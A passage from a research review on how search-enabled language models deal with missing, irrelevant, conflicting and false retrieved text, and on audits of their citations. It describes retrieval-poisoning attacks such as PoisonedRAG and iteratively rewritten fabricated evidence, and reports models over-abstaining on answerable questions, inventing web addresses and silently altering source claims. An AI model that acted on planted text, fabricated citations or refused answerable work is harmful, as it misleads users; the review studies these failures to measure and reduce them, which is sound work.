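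Several current models are good at declining to answer when evidence is missing, but some decline too often. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which models use tools to answer questions about satellite images, included 12 questions that the available evidence could not settle. Each model tried them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 5. On 41 answerable questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained 58.5% of the time and was right in 98.0% of the answers it gave. GPT-6 Sol abstained 8.1% of the time and was right in 77.9%. Per 100 attempts, that is about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one for Astra, compared with 72 right and 20 wrong for Sol. Astra would meet a strict limit on wrong answers that Sol would exceed, but it would leave most questions unanswered. These are image questions, so the rates may not carry over to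 text.

Recognising that a question lacks necessary information and declining to answer it are separate skills. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models may note the missing information in their working, then give a definite answer anyway. Rewarding them during training for correct answers and correct refusals made this less common but did not eliminate it.

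### Irrelevant text

Models can fairly easily reject text on an entirely different subject. In a test on legal questions, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) replaced the passages that supported the answer with random ones. The rate of correct refusals was 95%.

Irrelevant text can also stop a model from giving an answer it has learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier experiments on six models that could answer a question from memory, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. When given an unrelated passage, such as one on medieval poetry, the models did not give the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases. Whether that is an error depends on the instructions, since a model told to use only the supplied text should not answer from memory.

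Search engines more often return text that is on topic but unhelpful. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts examine how GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B used such text. The models answered 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, once without passages and once with 16 passages from medical sources and Wikipedia. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least part of a statement that a good answer must include.

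Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per question. The share of its answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, or two answers. The share of individual statements that were accurate fell by less than 2 percentage points for both models. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the study is better evidence that these passages failed to help than that they did serious harm.

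Irrelevant passages seemed to reduce truthfulness more for Llama, the smaller model, than for GPT-4o. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. These comparisons involve different questions, however, and a question for which the search finds nothing useful may be harder anyway.

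Kim and colleagues then filtered out irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer to write a better query. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% without passages to as much as 64.8%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA but nothing on a second set, MedQA, where it was already right 92% of the time. Retrieval without these changes made GPT-4o less accurate on MedQA, whether it received one passage or 32. This fits the break-even calculation from Kale's data, in which search hurts a model that already answers most questions correctly.

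The number of unhelpful pages also matters. Pham and colleagues placed one helpful page among others that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. When the helpful page came first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 unhelpful pages to 3.9% with 30. The newer GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. Moving the helpful page to the middle made no consistent difference, so these models did not appear to overlook the middle as Mishra and colleagues describe.

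### Conflicting text

When sources disagree, the right response depends on why they disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions and asked trained annotators to classify the disagreements. If some pages are out of date, for example on how many people have visited the International Space Station, the answer should give the latest figure. If experts disagree, it should present both sides. If two pages describe different aspects of the subject, it should combine them.

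With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately 59% to 68% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, responded appropriately to only 36% of the questions on which opinions conflicted, even though the search results supported over 96% of its factual sentences. An answer can be faithful to a source and have accurate citations but still hide a disagreement by presenting only one side.

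Asking this model to identify the type of conflict before answering raised its score on conflicting opinions from 36% to 73%. Telling it the correct type raised the score to 88%. But even the best model identified the type correctly only 65% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded all the responses, including its own. Its grades matched human judgments in 89 of 100 checks.

SealQA tests whether models can find the right answer among conflicting or unhelpful search results. The table compares accuracy with and without search on 254 questions and on the 111 hardest of them.

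| Model | All 254: off → on | Hardest 111: off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% → 63.8% | 15.3% → 43.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9% → 60.2% | 6.3% → 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% → 20.5% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% → 11.0% | 5.4% → 1.8% |

Search greatly helped the GPT-5 models but appeared to halve DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the full set. R1's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, and from 24.3% to 9.9% on those whose answers change over several years. On questions whose answers change within a year, it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. But R1 received Google results pasted into its prompt, while the OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's own search. Pasted results did not help GPT-4.1 either, so part of the difference may come from the search system. The size of R1's loss is also uncertain because another table in the paper gives its accuracy as 19.3%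 without search and 15.4% with it.

These scores are weak evidence about error rates on ordinary questions. The hardest 111 are questions that several older models failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. Five researchers with free use of Google averaged only 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions from the larger set. GPT-5, the newest model tested, is now more than a year old. It was tested after the questions became public, so it might have found some of the answers online.

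### False text

In PoisonedRAG, an early demonstration of poisoned content, adding only five false passages per target question to a collection produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time, according to Setiawan's summary. That attack tested retrieval and the model together. Setiawan's own experiment gave the model the false passage directly and tested whether it would abstain.

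When told to abstain if the text was insufficient, the three small models answered at most 3% of the time when the answer was missing. They answered 41.6% of the time when one passage gave a false answer, repeating the planted name in 63% of those answers and giving the true one in only 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step changed little. The instruction concerns whether the text contains an answer, and the altered passage contains one.

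In a more elaborate experiment, *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made the false evidence progressively more convincing. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles and invented evidence for each. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another criticised its credibility, and a third rewrote it in response.

One claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones across Latin America. The first draft of the evidence was a social media comment expressing surprise that eclipses could do this. After three rounds, the evidence was a report that a Chilean national broadcaster had interviewed local astronomers about the disruption. The tested models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or less counted as correct. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy.

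| Evidence shown with the false claim | Obvious falsehoods | Subtle falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| First draft | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| After one round of rewriting | 76.6% | 38.8% |
| After two rounds | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| After three rounds | 63.0% | 25.6% |
| After five rounds | 62.6% | 24.6% |

Crude evidence made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, but one round of rewriting made it accept most of the subtle falsehoods. A safety test that uses only crude fabrications would therefore miss most of the problem. Reasoning did not protect the models. After three rounds, Qwen-turbo rejected 29.4% of the subtle falsehoods with reasoning on and 55.0% with it off.

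The test is close to a worst case. The models were prompted to judge each claim based on the supplied evidence, all of which favoured it, and could not look for anything else. Two human experts also reviewed a sample of the evidence and found most of it at least moderately credible. In a real search, a model might find pages that contradict the fabrication.

Wan and colleagues had another model attach a warning about the evidence's apparent purpose. With warnings written by GPT-4.1, GPT-5's accuracy on subtle falsehoods recovered from 25.6% to 64.4%. However, GPT-4.1 had also written the fabrications, and warnings from a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, raised accuracy only to 40.5%. Because every claim in the test was false, a model that distrusted everything would score 100%. The researchers prompted the warning model to write a warning whenever evidence implied that the claim was true, which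 genuine evidence for a true claim would also do.

### Following sources or trusting memory

A model that rejects text that conflicts with its training will handle fabricated evidence well, but it will also ignore correct updates. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, show how ordinary training can strengthen this tendency. They asked a small model questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer. They use the term "evidence bypass" for cases where the model answered correctly from the original paper and gave the same answer after the change.

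In training, the model wrote answers while a larger model supplied word-by-word corrections. Accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but accuracy on the altered papers fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. Bypass rose from 20.1% to 35.8%, with the largest increase for answers that the model already favoured without the paper. A developer who tested only on the original papers would see an improvement and miss that the model had become less responsive to its sources.

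Other kinds of training may have a similar effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that models trained to be helpful and safe silently change a source's claims when those claims conflict with what the models learned. Stronger models did this more, and reasoning before summarising made it worse. For a user who wants to know what a document says, this is an error even if the changed version is true.

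The best balance depends on how often the text is right. Consider only cases in which the text and the model's memory disagree and exactly one of them is correct. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the text is correct, *f* the share of correct texts the model follows, and *g* the share of false texts it follows. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=qf+(1-q)(1-g)$$

If training makes the model follow the text more often whether the text is right or wrong, raising both *f* and *g* by an amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*q* − 1)*d*. Accuracy improves if the text is right in more than half of the disagreements and worsens if it is right in fewer. So the same training could make a model more accurate when it reads a hospital's checked guidelines and less accurate when it reads pages an attacker has targeted. A model that could weigh both sources well would usually follow the text when it is right (a high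 *f*) and rarely when it is wrong (a low *g*).

Attempts to achieve this have had mixed results. Setiawan had each model answer a second time without passages and abstain if it was reasonably confident in this second answer and the two conflicted. This cut answers to misleading questions from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, because a model could abstain when the passage was right and its memory was wrong. Checking the passages with a separate model that detects contradictions kept more of the correct answers, but it failed when the false passage and the answering model's memory supported the same wrong answer.

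Labelling which statements come from retrieved pages and which from the model's memory has a smaller effect. In an experiment that Huang reviews, keeping these labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that training only against misleading text can overcorrect and teach a model to distrust all text. Its method adds matched examples with correct and irrelevant text, so that distrusting all text also lowers the model's score in training.

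Xu and colleagues trained their model on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question. This recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy that ordinary training had lost on altered papers, and kept 80% to 85% of the accuracy it had gained on the originals. Showing the larger model which words determined the answer worked even better, raising accuracy to 60.6% on the originals and 52.6% on the altered papers. Accuracy and responsiveness to a source can therefore improve together. But the altered papers contained invented facts, and following them counted as correct, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can recognise a false source. The training may also make the model easier to mislead.

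The wording of a false passage also affects whether a test finds that models follow the text or their memory. Huang notes that models often keep their remembered answer when an experimenter only swaps a name, but readily accept a coherent alternative account. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single conflicting source at least 94% of the time. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text sways models' answers least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Changing facts are among those for which people most need search.

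### How often bad text arrives

These experiments measure what happens if a model receives bad text, but not how often it will. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the results for only 5 of their 458 questions, about 1%. They chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so this isn't a random sample of searches. They also counted misinformation only when sources disagreed, so they would have missed a falsehood that every page repeated. Conflicts of all kinds are more common. Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25% of sets of passages retrieved from the web contain conflicting information.

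To get an overall error rate, a tester has to combine the two kinds of measurement:

$$\text{error rate}=\sum_{c}w_c e_c$$

*w* is the share of questions for which the search returns text of type *c*, and *e* is the model's error rate on that type. Suppose a model errs on 3% of questions with good text, 20% with incomplete text and 60% with false text. If the search returns these for 90%, 8% and 2% of questions, the overall error rate is 5.5%. If false text rises to 10% of questions and good text falls to 82%, the error rate rises to about 10.1%, although the model has not changed.

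Using the formula, a tester could carry part of a certificate over to a new search index by keeping the error rates for each type of text and measuring only the new shares. This works only if each type is about equally difficult in both indexes. Wan and colleagues' results cast doubt on that for false text, since GPT-5 rejected 99.0% of the subtle falsehoods with the first draft but 25.6% with the third rewrite, although both texts are false. The shares also differ by subject and change when someone plants false pages. This is why audits of public assistants use planted stories, and why formal guarantees against corrupted documents assume a limit on how many documents an attacker can control.

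## Checks of whether cited sources exist and support the answer

Unlike researchers who give a model chosen passages, auditors of finished products don't know exactly what the model read. They see only the answer and the pages it cites, so they check the citations. A cited page may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it but be a poor source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, notes that readers can often infer from a list of citations only that the sources exist, and sometimes can't reliably infer even that.

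### Citation recall and citation precision

The two standard measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims about the world that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that support the claims they are attached to. A product that cited hundreds of pages after every sentence might have high recall but would have low precision.

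Suppose a product answers a question about the Eiffel Tower with four claims and three citations.

| Claim | Cited page | What the page contains | Claim fully supported | Citation counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | A | The opening date | Yes | Yes |
| It is 330 metres tall and has three levels for visitors | B | The height only | No | No |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | C | A list of the tower's restaurants | No | No |
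| Painters repaint it about every seven years | None | – | No | – |

Recall is 1 in 4, or 25%, and precision is 1 in 3, or 33%, even though all four claims are true.

Page B doesn't count because it supports only half of its claim. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a partly supporting citation counts if the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. If the answer had also cited a page D describing the three levels, both B and D would count. Recall would rise to 2 in 4 and precision to 3 in 4.

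Liu and colleagues asked each of four products 1,450 questions in early 2023. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the citations and rated how useful the answers seemed on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
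| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Later papers often quote the average recall of 51.5%, but YouChat lowers that figure substantially, and the other three products average 65.0%. YouChat also received the highest ratings for usefulness, while Bing Chat, which had the best precision, received the lowest. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether citations support the answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that products which copied closely from their sources cited them more accurately but included text that didn't help the reader.

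Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google searches that a short passage from Wikipedia could answer and 44.3% on open-ended essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. A certificate for citations would need to specify the type of question it covers, as a certificate for correctness does.

Newer results vary at least as much. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions one benchmark on which systems' citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so the figures don't show whether citations have improved since 2023.

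### Pages that do not exist

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles, using ten articles from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools fabricated links, cited copies of articles on other sites, and usually guessed when they should have declined to answer. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations.

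Rao and colleagues measured invented addresses on a larger scale. They tried to open every web address that ten models and agents had cited in response to 100 research questions. Two of the ten were deep-research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. If an address was dead, the researchers looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted the address as invented if they found none. The table shows five of the ten systems, none of which is a current model.

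| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Gemini's agent cited about 113 web addresses per report, so an average report contained about 15 that Rao and colleagues count as invented. OpenAI's agent cited about 41 per report, of which they count one or two as invented.

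Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. The opposite error is also possible, because an invented address passes as live if the website redirects visitors to its home page instead of showing an error.

They also conclude that deep-research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, and the rate for OpenAI's agent was below the average for ordinary search. One agent was much worse than the other, so the data don't show that deep research causes more invention.

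The two columns of dead links give a clue to how each system produces its addresses. About two thirds of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once worked, which suggests that it found them in an outdated index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4o with search, had an archived copy. These models may have made up plausible addresses instead of copying them from search results, though Rao and colleagues could not inspect the products to confirm this.

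Models without search invent references more often. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 55% of the references GPT-3.5 wrote from memory, and 18% of GPT-4's, did not exist. The comparison is loose because that study covered older models and academic references, but search seems to make invented references less common, though they still occur.

The rate of dead links can also vary by subject. In a second test, on questions written by experts in 32 fields, 4.0% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

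Dead links are easier to fix than other citation errors because a program can detect them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because the sites blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the true rates are probably one or two percentage points higher.

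The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-5-nano, a small model, called the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. So a certificate for one model with a link checker would not carry over to another model with the same checker.

### Pages that do not support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their system, SourceCheckup, generates medical questions, splits each model's answer into statements, and has a language model decide whether the cited pages support them. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of the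 statements, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that the automated judge agreed with doctors 88% of the time. Wu and colleagues also concluded that models with search don't invent web addresses, but later results from Rao and colleagues contradict this.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, audited nine public products with 303 questions. More than half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the rest. The researchers recorded which sources each statement in an answer cited and had GPT-5 judge which sources supported that statement.

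Their "citation accuracy" is close to citation precision. Their "unsupported statements" measure is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. It is more lenient than citation recall because a listed source counts even if the answer doesn't cite it for that statement.

| Product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
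| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5's deep-research mode did far better than its ordinary search. If these figures are right, a citation result for one mode of a product is weak evidence about another mode that runs on the same model. The 40% to 80% range for citation accuracy in *DeepTRACE*'s abstract excludes GPT-5's 31.4% with ordinary search.

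### Whether the 97.5% figure describes the product

A figure of 97.5% would mean that Perplexity's sources supported almost nothing relevant in its reports. Its other figures make this hard to believe. An average report had about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or roughly six citations. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those led to a page that supported the statement.

The judge, GPT-5, classed 22.5% of the statements as relevant, or about seven per report. If 97.5% of these were unsupported, only one relevant statement in every six reports had any support. Both results can be true only if the judge classed nearly all the correctly cited statements as irrelevant. But its instructions, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues print in an appendix, state that sentences with a citation are "almost always core statements".

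The figures for two other products suggest a possible error in the calculation. For GPT-5 deep research, 87.5% of statements were relevant and 12.5% were unsupported. For GPT-5 with search, the figures were 41.1% and 58.9%. Each pair adds up to exactly 100%, although the two measures have different denominators and need not add up to that. The calculation may have counted irrelevant statements, such as introductions, as unsupported. If it did the same for Perplexity, irrelevant statements would account for 77.5 of the 97.5 percentage points.

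The method could also have inflated the figures for every product. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of cited pages that could not be opened, so a statement that depended on one of them would count as unsupported. In 100 checks, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

The 97.5% figure probably reflects the scoring more than the product, so it isn't a reliable estimate of Perplexity's error rate. The true rate could still be high, since about four in ten of Perplexity's citations failed the accuracy check.

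### Google's AI Overviews before and after an update

The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that builds tools for training and checking AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA into Google, took screenshots of the overviews and converted them to text. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked every claim against the cited sources.

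After Google had moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3, Oumi could assess 1,609 of them.

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Wrong | 137 | 9% |

The 91% and the 39% measure different things. An overview is correct if it gives the right answer to the question, whatever else it contains, but it is fully supported only if the sources back every claim in it. For example, an overview that gives the right birth year and adds an unsupported remark about the person's career is correct but not fully supported.

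The sources supported 67% of 4,876 claims, and the overviews averaged about three claims each. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 30% of three-claim overviews would be fully supported (0.67³). The actual share was at least 39%, so unsupported claims tended to cluster in some overviews.

"Supported" also has a narrow meaning here, because the judge saw only the cited passage and the page's title and address. Google's citations often link to a short passage within a page, and Oumi used only overviews whose citations all took this form. A claim confirmed only elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have read more than the passages it cited.

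Oumi had also run the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews. Accuracy across the full runs rose from 85% to 91% after the model changed, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. To compare how well the cited sources supported the answers, Oumi used the 158 questions with usable overviews and citations from both runs.

| Result on the 158 shared questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
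|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 answers, although The Decoder presents them as shares of the correct answers. The shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%.

With only 158 questions, the true rise could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points, rather than the measured 19, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance, though accuracy also improved in the larger runs. The questions are not a random sample, because they are the ones for which Google provided passages that Oumi could locate both times.

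Google may also have changed how it selects the passages it links to. If the newer system linked to shorter passages, measured support would fall even if the full pages supported the overviews as well as before. Checking both sets of overviews against the full pages would show whether this happened.

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". He argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about three points, and questioned whether Oumi should have to test Google's product on Google's dataset.

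That reply partly addresses the complaint about wrong answers in the test, though three points matters when the measured error rate is 9%. It doesn't address the complaint about realism, since both versions contain the same kind of question. OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that at least one model had answered wrong, so overviews may be more accurate on ordinary searches. Neither complaint explains why support fell on the same 158 questions.

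If the result holds up, one update made the overviews more accurate but less well supported. Suppose a certificate had limited wrong answers to 10% and correct answers with unsupported claims to 50%. On the shared questions, ignoring sampling error, Gemini 2 would have exceeded only the first limit and Gemini 3 only the second. A tester who repeated only the accuracy test after the update would have reported an improvement and missed the decline in support.

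### Pages that support the claim but are poor sources

Recall and precision don't measure whether a page is reliable, so an answer that repeats a blog's error can score perfectly on both. In a New York Times example relayed by The Decoder, an overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contained conflicting information. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in Oumi's data.

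Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI products cite AI-written pages. They submitted 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract as AI-generated.

| Product | Share of cited pages flagged as AI-generated |
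|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The ranking of the bottom two is uncertain because ChatGPT's 7.3% is 765 out of all 10,453 pages it cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. Its share among readable pages must be higher.

The overall 16% is probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%. That estimate assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm.

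An AI-written page may be accurate, but it may also contain another model's hallucinations, which look like independent evidence when a product cites the page.

The 25 most-cited sites, including Wikipedia and many government sites, received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the AI-generated pages. A developer who restricts search to established sites would avoid most AI-written pages, but the results would not apply to the same model searching the open web.

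The audit also found that 8.8% of the 2,848 answers had no citations, even though the researchers had switched search on where it was optional. For health questions, the share was nearly 12%. Any measure based only on citations leaves out these answers.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Most of these studies use a language model to decide whether a page supports a claim, and models differ in how much support they require. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) had three models judge 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. They report that between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims were unsupported, depending on how strict the judge was.

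Some of that range must come from differences between subjects. All three judges agreed on 87.7% of the claims, so their overall rates can't differ by more than 12.3 points. Even so, a product could pass a 10% limit with one judge and fail it with another.

GPT-5.2 was the strictest judge, mainly because it more often classed claims as overstated. Human annotators also disagree about such cases. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 87.8% of 49 claims, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 82.4% of the time and with the other 94.1%, on separate samples. Most of the unsupported claims exaggerated the video or added a detail that was not in it, such as an exact percentage, rather than contradicting it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suspect that these details came from the model's training.

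*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measured how well its judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with human assessors. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the judge and the assessors, and 0.71 between the assessors themselves. A judge like this agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with one another, but neither figure is high enough to distinguish products that differ only slightly.

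A judge's small errors also add up when a study counts only fully supported answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, with each error independent of the others. It would reject about 9% of fully supported answers with three claims and about 46% of those with 20. Long reports would look much worse than short answers even if their sources were equally good.

Oumi checked its judge by hand on 25 overviews and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That sample contained roughly 75 claims, so a type of error that never appeared in it could still occur about 4% of the time. Errors of that size could shift the 39% figure by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the 19-point change between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 unless the judge made more errors on one model's writing than on the other's.

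### When a true but unsupported claim is an error

A correct answer with a useless citation does little harm to someone settling a bet about who sang a song. But a doctor checking a dose needs to be able to confirm it, and a lawyer in court must be able to produce the case behind a correct statement of the law. Stanford HAI's article *Generating Medical Errors* argues that references let doctors and patients verify an answer and guard against hallucinations. Dassen and colleagues give an example in which a model states a correct fact but cites a document that conflicts with it. A careful reader who followed the citation might reject the correct answer.

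Testers also differ on which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues want one for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. HallOumi++ has a separate label for common knowledge. A certificate that limits unsupported claims would have to specify which rule it uses.

Support is also an imperfect sign of truth. In Oumi's data, about 12% of unsupported claims appeared in overviews that got the answer wrong, compared with about 6% of supported claims. An unsupported claim is therefore a reason for caution, but most of them appeared in overviews that answered correctly.

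Some unsupported claims are probably closed-book answers with a citation attached. If Gemini adds a percentage from its training to a summary of a video, the chance that the percentage is right depends on the model's memory, not the video. Closed-book error rates are therefore still relevant to the parts of a search-enabled product's answers that its sources don't cover.

When a hospital switches search off, a certificate that limits unsupported claims can't carry over, because the model no longer has retrieved pages to cite. A limit on wrong answers might still hold, but the hospital would need to test the model without search to find out.

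## Audits of public assistants with news questions and false stories

Auditors question the public versions of assistants, usually on the ordinary website with default settings. Some ask about current events, and others ask about stories they know to be false. People grade the answers against reporting or fact-checks they trust, so these audits can catch errors that citation checks miss, such as a false claim copied accurately from a web page.

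The results depend heavily on which questions the auditors choose.

### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, regularly tests about ten leading chatbots on false claims spreading online at the time. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, saying that chatbots now use whatever they find online to answer news questions they used to decline.

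The remaining answers were debunks, which corrected the false claim. Their share rose from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots corrected false claims more often as well as repeating them more often. Among the questions they answered, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

Even that smaller rise could have occurred without any answer getting worse. If the chatbots had handled the questions they used to answer exactly as before, the 31% they used to decline would have produced 17 percentage points of new false answers and 14 of new debunks, an error rate of 55% on those questions. That rate is plausible if they had mostly declined questions about very recent events, which are among the hardest to answer.

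The choice of month matters as much as the choice of year. The table adds figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covers July 2025.

| Month | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked | Repeated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

A comparison ending in July 2025 would have shown that chatbots had become slightly more reliable when they answered. The claims change from month to month, and some are harder to check. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026.

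NewsGuard's figures therefore don't prove that search caused the rise. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that during the year developers both gave chatbots web access and had them answer more prompts. The models and the false claims changed too, and NewsGuard ran no comparison with search off. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% a year later. Gaining search can't explain that decline, because Perplexity was already a search product when Liu and colleagues tested it in 2023.

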